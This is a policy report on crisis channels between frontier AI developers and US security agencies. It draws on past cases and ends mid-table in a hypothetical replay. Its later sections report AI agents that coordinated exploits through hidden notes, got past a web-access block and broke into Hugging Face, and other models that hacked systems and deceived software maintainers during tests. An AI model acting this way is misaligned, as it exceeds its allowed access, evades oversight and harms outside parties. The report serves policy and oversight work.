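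The FBI did not need to settle its disagreement with Apple over encryption to open Farook's iPhone. A better line to Apple would not have settled that disagreement, which continued after the case ended. The phone contained only information about his work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed by poor FBI* (2018). The FBI had no written procedure for checking whether it could open the phone itself before it told a court that it couldn't. An agency about to take a drastic measure against an AI developer could avoid the same mistake by having each of its technical offices, and their contractors, confirm in writing that they know of no alternative.

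### Silicon Valley Bank's unanswered warnings

Bank supervisors have more power than either Huawei's examiners or the FBI's engineers. They can read a bank's internal documents, question its managers in confidence and order it to change. Their example appeals to people who want to place examiners inside AI companies. Supervisors foresaw much of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, which lent mainly to technology start-ups, but did not prevent its failure on 10 March 2023.

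A dedicated team from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank alongside California's banking regulator. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

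The supervisors recorded these weaknesses one after another. In late 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank would cope if customers withdrew money. In May 2022 they criticized its board and risk management, and that November they issued a finding about its exposure to interest rates. By the time it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times the average for similar banks. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for far more on the morning of 10 March, and regulators closed the bank that morning.

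The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but it also criticized its own supervisors. They had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, described a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus when they should have acted. In 2022 they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement measure that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but after more than seven months they still had not delivered it.

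The law already allowed the supervisors to act, so a lack of authority probably doesn't explain the delay. But according to the review, Congress and the Fed had loosened the rules for banks of this size after 2018, and a change in policy at the top had made supervisors less assertive. An examiner who expects superiors to reject a tough order will probably want more evidence before proposing one. Barr joined the Fed only in July 2022, so the review was partly a judgement on his predecessor's policies. But California's regulator published its own critical review ten days later, and both agencies promised tighter supervision in their reports, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023).

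Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had good grounds for a tough order but kept writing findings instead. This was the opposite of the FBI's failure in its dispute with Apple, where it took a drastic step before finding out whether it needed to. Regular contact may encourage delays like the supervisors', because each new finding feels like action and leaves the relationship intact. A developer could likewise keep an agency satisfied for a long time by acknowledging every safety warning and scheduling a meeting about it, without fixing anything.

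### Did the channels lack information, authority or political support?

| Case | Form of contact | Who made the final decision | What it achieved | Main reason it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Resident laboratory with a joint board | Britain's National Security Council | Detailed knowledge of flaws and a gradual exit | US sanctions and British politics |
| TikTok | Confidential talks with a committee of agencies | Congress, then the president | A draft that shaped the later settlement | Officials did not believe they could monitor compliance, and Congress stepped in |
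| Apple | On-call staff and visiting engineers | Prosecutors and a judge | Data and technical advice | Information did not reach the right people inside the FBI |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Dedicated supervisors | Federal Reserve officials | Many accurate warnings | Supervisors were slow to use their authority |

Missing information was the main problem only in the Apple case, and there the government already had the information. The companies in the other three cases were in regular contact with officials who knew a great deal about them. This should lower expectations of what a developer can achieve by adding another contact point. The cases also bear on the objection about unequal parties, since the government's greater power did not stop Huawei from sharing its code or TikTok from making large concessions. But the officials who dealt with the companies could not bind the politicians above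 them, much as Emil Michael's emails with Dario Amodei did not bind Pete Hegseth.

The ability to sue made a limited difference. TikTok fought its case to the Supreme Court and lost, because judges were reluctant to second-guess Congress on national security. Apple never got a ruling, but its refusal delayed matters for five weeks, during which the FBI found another way into the phone. A legal challenge that delays a measure can substitute for a standing channel if someone uses the time to look for alternatives.

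Huawei and TikTok are imperfect comparisons for American AI developers because both had ties to China that inspections and good conduct could not remove. A developer based in San Francisco does not have that problem, so its disputes with an agency should be easier to settle, unless officials come to distrust its leaders as much as they distrusted ByteDance.

All four cases are also famous because something went wrong. The foreign-investment committee was monitoring more than 200 security agreements and similar conditions by the end of 2022, and hardly any of them made the news. Some of those companies may be breaking their promises undetected, but most of the agreements have probably allowed a business to keep operating when the government might otherwise have blocked it. TikTok's draft agreement was unusual because it covered an app with around 170 million American users, which made it a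 much bigger political issue than an agreement with a typical factory or software firm. Frontier AI developers attract similar public attention, so their agreements may be as exposed to politics as TikTok's was.

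## What channels link frontier developers and security agencies today?

Frontier developers now deal regularly with several US agencies, mostly under voluntary arrangements that began in 2026. These arrangements mainly cover software flaws and tests of new models, and hardly any include a procedure for disagreements.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The oldest arrangement dates from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a testing centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major new models before and after release. NIST mostly writes technical standards. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues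 order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports a 29 September order that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence", which the new name fits.

Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The centre tests their models for cybersecurity risks, misuse and other dangers to national security before public release. The website Doolpa (2026) says the tests also cover biological and chemical weapons and hidden behaviours such as back doors, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have renegotiated their own agreements.

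Citing CNBC and Reuters, Doolpa also reports that the companies will hand over versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers need these because they can't otherwise tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have carried it out. They could also compare these versions with the public ones to estimate how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, which was the main factual question in the June dispute.

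CAISSI cannot block a release or order a shutdown, and a developer can stop cooperating at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests. The publicly announced terms also don't promise a developer a warning or hearing before another office acts on the test results, and they did not require Howard Lutnick to consult the centre's researchers before he sent the export-control letter in June.

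### Review by the National Security Agency

President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking skills and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

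A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organizations that get a model before the public does. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Some press coverage has described the 30-day maximum as a minimum. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would have to provide access at least 30 days before public release. Under the order, a developer that gave officials ten days of access would have done what the government asked.

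The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This does not formally conflict with the order, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and the order leaves every agency's existing powers intact. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore can't rely on the word "voluntary" for protection against an agency that has other powers.

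Officials had until 1 August to design a framework for these reviews. A White House official told reporters that they had met the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August the administration went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended the briefings. This has annoyed critics and smaller companies.

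According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the company's own. If so, the engineers best placed to fix a flaw may have trouble accessing the model while the government examines it.

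Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves little time for changes. A developer that hears of an objection on day 25 has to either postpone its launch or go ahead despite the objection. It may not know whether the whole government objects, since officials from various agencies take part in the review and no single office runs it. The order has the NSA director decide whether a model is covered, but it names nobody to decide what should happen if the review finds a problem. The framework as described could easily lead to another dispute over whether the government objected to a launch, as happened with Fable.

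The reviews at least happen before a launch, when a compromise is easiest. The government had already worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The framework makes that practice more regular. The Congressional Research Service warns that a major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and model design.

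### Software flaws, data centres and contracts

The same order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to find and confirm software vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. It also coordinates scans for flaws so that, for example, a hospital's security staff do not mistake a friendly scan for an attack. The Next Web reports that the White House also launched an effort called Gold Eagle to coordinate cyber defence with AI.

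New software flaws turn up every day, so the clearinghouse could produce the steady, routine contact that has kept other channels working. But the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, and the order does not mention flaws in a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak of Fable.

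Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies protect their data centres and advanced models. That help could include shared intelligence, joint tests and technical support. A developer that suspects a foreign spy of stealing its model weights can therefore turn to these agencies, which share its interest in stopping the theft.

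Contracts are another regular channel. In May the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under an ordinary federal procurement contract, a supplier can file a formal claim, which the contracting officer must decide, and can appeal the decision. Much of the Pentagon's work with AI companies uses looser "other transaction" agreements, which usually fall outside that procedure. And a contracting officer who can settle a payment dispute still cannot overrule the Secretary of War on which uses of AI the military will accept.

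### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI security researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton later traced the incident back to early May. According to Nolan's summary of their talk, agents testing an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partly finished exploits and divided up the work. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

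OpenAI had evidence of the problem in its own repository for about two months. A hotline to Washington would have helped only if somebody at the company had read the notes and understood them. The company also seems not to have acted on staff warnings. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that emails seen by The New York Times show that executives pressed for faster testing and that staff had raised concerns about security months before the attack.

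Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems three times during tests. Meta then disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet because a contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured a test environment. The model found a vulnerability in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. Irregular insisted that this was a configuration mistake of the kind Anthropic had reported, not an escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). The hacked company needed a warning in either case, though the distinction matters to engineers.

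The June order does not require a developer to tell any agency that its own model has attacked someone, and it does not protect a developer that reports promptly. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally punishes intentional access, so a developer that lost control of a test may well have committed no federal crime, but its lawyers will still hesitate to let an engineer call the FBI. OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack in a California court, where the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anything the company tells an agency could become evidence in such a case.

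California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable public authority within 24 hours. The definition of such an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. The office manages emergencies and has no power over export controls or defence contracts.

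### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Alarm over such incidents helped bring technology executives to the White House on 29 September. That day, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from launching cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have an independent board committee oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

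The accord does little to connect developers with security agencies. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but these meetings will mostly be among themselves. The four practices do not include reporting anything to an agency, and they give the government no duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord could still help indirectly. A company with a dedicated team watching its agents is more likely to notice the next message board, and an agency may believe an auditor's report more readily than the company's own assurances. The regular meetings would also be a natural place to agree on Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks, though the signatories would have to invite Amazon and Microsoft, which helped draft the scale but did not sign the accord.

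On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Director coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not issue export-control letters or sign the Pentagon's contracts. However, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act lets the Director order intelligence agencies to remove a supplier's products. A developer that confides in the Force would be talking to an organization whose head can exclude it as a supplier, much as Anthropic was when it negotiated with Emil Michael.

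### Whom should a developer call?

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the story, describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department and notes that the arrangement has raised concerns about the division's independence.

The arrangement has one advantage for a developer with urgent news, because a technical finding that used to stop at NIST may now reach the president's staff within hours. In both of Anthropic's disputes, people senior to those it was talking to made the final decisions. If White House staff had known in June what the centre's researchers thought of Fable's safeguards, they might have been less alarmed.

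Informal reporting gives nobody a duty to pass a message on, and it may leave no record. A developer that tells CAISI about a flaw cannot know whether the White House or the Commerce Secretary has heard about it. The arrangement also makes the centre's findings less useful for settling disputes between agencies and developers. Both sides can accept a finding if they believe the tester is impartial, but that is harder to believe if its staff answer to political officials who have already taken a side. Developers may then become more cautious about handing over models without safeguards.

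The right office depends on the problem. A developer should take a flaw in widely used software to the clearinghouse, and a question about an unreleased model's hacking ability to the NSA. Evidence that a model could help make a biological weapon should go to CAISSI. An objection to an export-control letter has to go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in the same department as CAISSI but has different staff and powers.

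The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, a failure of the developer's own security and a victim outside the company, so it does not fit neatly into any of these categories. OpenAI could reasonably have called CISA, the NSA, the FBI or CAISI. A company in that position will probably call the official it knows best, who may lack the power to act and may not routinely tell the other agencies.

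### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does much the same work as CAISI. It tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements and can't stop a company from releasing one. This lack of power may make it easier for developers to be candid about flaws, but it also means the institute can't protect a developer if another part of the British government decides to act.

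Nolan reports that in July 2026 the institute's own cybersecurity tests produced 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, manipulated the people who maintain real software projects and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and a system to watch tests as they happen. (The actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the gap between 17 and two is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than the other.)

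In this case, a government tester had an urgent warning to give. Anthropic and OpenAI had made the models, but the institute was running them and was best placed to tell GitHub what was happening. A channel that carries reports only from companies to governments would not have helped.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

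| Type of incident | Time for the first report under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably belong in the five-day category, though it is less clear how the duty applies to a model the company has not yet released in Europe. These deadlines suit an office investigating what went wrong, but they are too slow for stopping an attack. In June, less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter.

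The Act also gives developers a formal way to respond to the regulator's concerns about a model, which no American arrangement offers. If the Commission thinks a model is too dangerous, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an adverse decision, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards.

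The structured dialogue is still untested under pressure, because the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only in August 2026. The AI Office is also a civilian regulator, and the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a European defence ministry had the same dispute with a developer that the Pentagon had with Anthropic, the structured dialogue would not cover it.

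### Which arrangement would handle a dispute?

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What the parties exchange | Who decides | Time allowed | Notice or hearing before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI testing | Voluntary agreements | Models and test results | The company, on release | Before and after release | None announced |
| NSA-led review | Executive order | Models and assessments | The NSA director, on which models are covered | Up to 30 days | None in the order |
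| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Executive order | Software flaws and patches | The Treasury leads | No deadline for messages in the order | None |
| September accord | Signed pledge | Safety standards, among the companies | Each company | Regular meetings | None |
| British institute | Voluntary agreements | Models and test results | The company, on release | Before and after release | None, but the institute cannot ban a model |
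| EU AI Act | Statute | Documents and incident reports | The European Commission | 2 to 15 days for a first incident report | Normally at least ten working days |

Governments and companies set up the American arrangements to learn what new models can do and to get software fixed. Only the EU's arrangement includes a procedure for when an official wants to restrict a model and the developer objects. American developers have to rely on statutes such as the 2018 supply-chain act for any right to be notified.

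If Amazon found another way around a released model's safeguards and called the White House tomorrow evening, the NSA-led review would not apply, because it ends before release. The clearinghouse handles flaws in other software, and the accord's board committees might not meet for weeks. CAISSI could test the finding overnight if asked, and it may already have a version of the model without safeguards, which would save time. If the model was Anthropic's, the company's new round-the-clock team could answer questions within minutes. The Commerce Secretary could still send an export-control letter the next afternoon without consulting CAISSI or Anthropic's team.

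## Which channel design fits AI developers and security agencies?

A developer and an agency need to be able to test a reported flaw together within hours, before the agency orders a model offline. No past channel did exactly that, but most of the parts of such a channel have a precedent. The ratings below cover whether each part serves its own purpose, because that is easier to show than whether it would prevent a ban.

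| Part of the design | Best supporting case | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers at all hours | The Washington–Moscow link in 1967 | Strong for fast delivery, weak for changing anyone's decision |
| An official with power to pause a measure | The India–Pakistan ceasefire call of May 2025 | Moderate: the officers could give the orders, but both governments already wanted to stop |
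| A standard message for a flaw | Missile notifications between Washington and Moscow | Moderate: a missile launch is easier to describe than a flaw in a model |
| A notice period with an exception | The supply-chain act of 2018 | Weak: the Pentagon excluded Anthropic without waiting |
| Confirmation from the people who will act | The attacks in Kunduz and Gaza | Strong evidence of the problem, none yet that this cures it |
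| A scheduled technical review | The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement | Fairly strong: the navies changed their behaviour after complaints |
| Exercises | Hourly tests of the Moscow link | Weak: they test equipment and staff, not decisions |
| A written record | The FBI's search for a way into Farook's iPhone | Moderate: poor records hid a gap in the search, but a log might not have closed it |
| A line that stays open during litigation | The naval review after the invasion of Afghanistan | Moderate: the navies were not suing each other |

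### Who answers, and who can say "wait"

The government should run one duty desk for all its agencies, so that a developer with an urgent problem doesn't have to guess which office to call. The desk would log each message, forward it and wake the right people, but it would not decide anything. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. A federal desk and one at each of the six companies that signed the September accord would need about 35 people. If each person cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be about $10.5 million a year, and the companies would pay most of it.

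CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* proposes that the Department of Homeland Security lead preparations for AI emergencies, since it already coordinates the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure. CISA is part of that department, so it could host the desk. But it would not be an entirely neutral host, because the 2018 supply-chain act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exclude a supplier from civilian agencies.

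Finding an official who can pause a measure is harder, because a duty officer cannot tell a cabinet secretary to wait, but a secretary can agree in advance to do so. The Commerce Secretary, for example, could sign a standing instruction that no export-control letter goes to a frontier developer until the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security has the testers' findings and the company's reply, or until an agreed deadline passes. The bureau's head could then hold a letter for a few hours. The secretary could still overrule him, but only in writing and with a reason. The president could overrule both, and no agreement between an agency and a company can remove that power.

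CAISSI should not decide when a model goes offline. PBS News has already reported concerns about its independence, and this power would make its testers even harder to believe.

The developer needs an executive with similar power, who can switch off a model or one of its features at any hour without calling a board meeting.

### What a warning should contain

By Anthropic's account, the June call gave it a demand and a deadline but no evidence. A standard message would have four fields.

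- **Evidence:** the exact prompts and outputs, in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the result within an hour.
- **Severity:** a score on an agreed scale, and how confident the sender is in it.
- **Requested action:** the mildest step that would meet the concern, such as blocking one technique or suspending one feature.
- **Deadline:** when the sender needs an answer, and what it intends to do if none arrives.

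The severity field needs two scales, one for the jailbreak and one for the model, because a clever jailbreak of a harmless model doesn't matter much. Anthropic's draft scale rates the jailbreak. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes a government scale that would rate the model, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. Government scientists and security agencies would, within six months, publish the hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires.

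Sometimes the evidence will be secret. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, suggests using "tear lines", which are less classified versions of a document for people without full clearance. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she also points out that a company can break export-control law by passing on findings that would help someone build a weapon, so staying silent is safer. The government would have to promise not to penalize companies for reports they send through the desk in good faith, because otherwise they would be least likely to send the most alarming ones.

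### How much notice, and when to give none

Once a developer has the message, it needs time to answer. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order if the threat is real. Three days is probably too long to leave a suspected flaw in a public model untouched. In the earlier worked example, waiting for the developer's answer was worthwhile for up to about 13 hours, so 12 hours would be a reasonable default deadline for a first answer. The 72 hours would work better as the longest an emergency order can last before the government has to justify it.

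An agency should be able to skip the notice period when serious harm could happen before it ends. The test for this exception could start with the definition of catastrophic risk in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But a powerful model may carry such a risk for as long as it exists, so the official should also have to explain in writing why the harm could happen within the next twelve hours.

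The notice period should depend on how many outsiders rely on the model. A sudden shutdown harms customers, and Rasser argues that repeated ones would push foreign buyers towards cheaper Chinese models. No customer depends on a model that a company is still testing internally, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, so the company should stop the test at once and discuss it afterwards.

A developer that plans to withdraw a model from an agency should also have to tell the agency weeks ahead, unless someone is using the model to cause harm. The Pentagon feared that a supplier might disable its systems during a war, and a notice clause in the contract would partly address that fear.

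### Making sure the right person has read it

The desk should not count a message as delivered until the official who would sign an order has replied with a one-sentence summary of it. If no reply comes within half an hour, the desk would call that official's deputy. The developer's desk would do the same with the engineer who has to block the technique. An automatic receipt isn't enough, since even the two receipts MSF got from people did not prevent the attack on its hospital.

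Both sides would write in the same log. An official who objects to a launch would have to enter the objection there, so that nobody could later dispute whether he had made one. The log would also record which milder steps each side considered. The messages can stay confidential, but the rules should be public so that outsiders can tell when an agency or a company has broken them. In October, two months after the White House finished its framework for reviewing new models, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it.

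The engineers and officials who handled the incidents would go through the log together every three months. The navies met once a year, but a developer may replace the model that caused the trouble before a yearly meeting takes place. The review should exclude lobbyists and cover false alarms, slow answers and messages that reached the wrong office. It should end with changes to the rules.

Hersman recommends tabletop exercises, in which officials and company staff talk through an invented crisis. These would help people learn one another's jobs. They should also include unannounced practice messages at inconvenient hours, because participants in a scheduled exercise know that something is coming. The most useful exercise would require the bureau's head to hold a mock order while someone playing an impatient secretary telephones him, because the arrangement is most likely to fail at that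 point.

Keeping the line open during a lawsuit takes some legal preparation. US courts already refuse to treat a settlement offer as proof of a disputed claim, though they may admit it for other purposes. The agreement could add that answering a call does not concede any point in the case, and that duty staff will discuss only safety and security while the lawyers handle the case. Neither side could promise to withhold the log from a judge who orders its release, so both should expect to defend what they write in it.

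### Four complete designs

These parts together form an incident agreement with a duty desk and a regular review. Governments could also build something simpler or much more ambitious.

| Design | Speed | Credibility | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hotline | Minutes | Low, since the agency has only the company's word | Only what the people on the call have | Low, about $10 million a year on the estimate above |
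| Incident agreement with periodic review | Minutes for alerts, months for corrections to the rules | Grows with each claim that a tester confirms | A short pause, if a secretary agrees to it beforehand | Low to moderate, mostly for testers |
| Shared threat centre | Fast for cleared staff, slow to set up | High on secret threats | None over another agency's orders | High: secure buildings, computers and clearances |
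| Resident examiners | Immediate, if the examiners already know the model | Highest, if they stay independent | Whatever Congress grants | Highest |

A hotline alone would be better than nothing and could start within weeks. But in June it would have passed Anthropic's assurances to officials who had no reason to trust them. The incident agreement adds a tester both sides might believe and needs no new law.

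Testing would be its main expense. Rasser says the Commerce Department's centre has about 30 staff and cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year. He argues that testers could examine a frontier model in three days, despite some people's doubts, because they would only have to check one specific claim against results they already hold, which is much less work than a full evaluation. He also points out that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations.

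### The threat centre

Hersman's proposal is the most detailed plan for a shared centre. She calls the June shutdown a "pickup game" in which the government and industry made up the rules as they went. Her AI Threat Fusion Center would bring together people from intelligence agencies and AI companies every day. It would test models against classified information about real threats and give companies a regular way to report suspicious users. She would start with biological weapons, where she expects the next alarm and where neither side has an established way to share what it knows.

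Companies would share patterns of suspicious behaviour and dangerous prompts, but not proprietary information or logs that identify users. A firewall would keep regulators and prosecutors from using the shared data to punish anyone, and both government and industry would help govern the centre. Huawei's experience supports having a firewall, since British officials cited reports from its own evaluation centre when they banned its equipment. Hersman quotes a related proposal, from Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, for a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks.

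The firewall's one difficulty arises when a company tells the centre about a grave flaw and then refuses to fix it. People remain in danger if the government cannot use the report at all, but companies will stop making reports if officials can use them freely. A sensible compromise would let officials use a report to order a temporary protective step, but not to fine the company or exclude it from contracts.

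The centre would be slow to build because clearances take a long time. Clearances also go only to US citizens, while frontier developers employ many people from other countries, so a small cleared group would have to explain a secret threat to colleagues without revealing it. The centre would not have stopped the June letter either, because the Commerce Secretary would still have decided alone. It would work best as an addition to the incident agreement, for threats that the duty desks cannot discuss on an ordinary line.

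Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the companies' security as a national-security responsibility, not a private business decision. An agency that helps protect a company from spies would talk often with the company's engineers about a goal they share. That would be good practice for harder conversations, although it wouldn't settle who may take a model offline.

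### Examiners inside the companies

The November framework would go further and place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards while engineers were still building them. The paper compares them to Pentagon staff inside weapons factories and to the officials overseeing large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Contractors supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face penalties for knowingly hiding them.

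Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a similar plan. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), government examiners would check that each developer follows binding federal standards. Accredited private verifiers would assist them later, once the market for verification services could resist capture by the developers. The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers from the start. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would each have to hire a licensed verifier and report critical safety incidents to an under secretary, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A verifier paid by the developer it checks has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem with company auditors.

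Some developers might accept inspectors. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that Dario Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories. The administration is more reluctant. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned in October that once government enters the field directly, it tends to want "to adjust the dials directly", and that this is hard to reverse (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). He prefers voluntary cooperation on testing.

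Cairncross's concern that examiners slowly turn into managers is reasonable, but in June the government did far more than make small adjustments while relying on voluntary cooperation. An examiner who had spent months with Fable's engineers could have told Washington within an hour how serious Amazon's report was. A more practical objection to starting with examiners is the number needed. Huawei's evaluation centre needed about 40 people for one company, so six companies at that rate would need 240, eight times the staff of the Commerce Department's centre. Telecoms equipment is a loose guide to AI models, so the real number could be quite different. Silicon Valley Bank also shows that examiners can understand a problem and still not act in time.

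Giving examiners a right of entry requires a law, and so does a lasting solution to the problem of authority. Rasser argues that Congress should create both an agency to evaluate models and a separate power to restrict them. Under his plan, the government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review its orders, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Remedies would escalate from a patch to narrower access, then temporary restrictions, and finally an emergency order. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* likewise calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model.

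In July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Such a power would be much safer with Rasser's conditions. Developers and agencies can start on the incident agreement while Congress debates the rest.

### The June directive, replayed

The following scenario is hypothetical, including every time of day. It assumes that the incident agreement was already in force on Thursday 11 June 2026, by which time Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards.

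At 8 pm Amazon sends the standard message to the federal desk, with a deadline of 8 am. By 8:30 the desk has forwarded it to Anthropic, the government's testers and the export-control bureau, and the head of the bureau has replied with a summary. At 9:30 Anthropic switches on a crude filter that blocks the exact technique and some harmless requests. Government testers and Anthropic's engineers then begin a joint test to try to reproduce Amazon's result. They also give the same code to other public models to find out how much Fable adds to what an attacker could already do.

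| Hypothetical time | If the flaw is minor | If the flaw is grave |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 11 pm | Other public models find the same vulnerabilities | Fable writes a working attack on hospital software that no other public model can produce |
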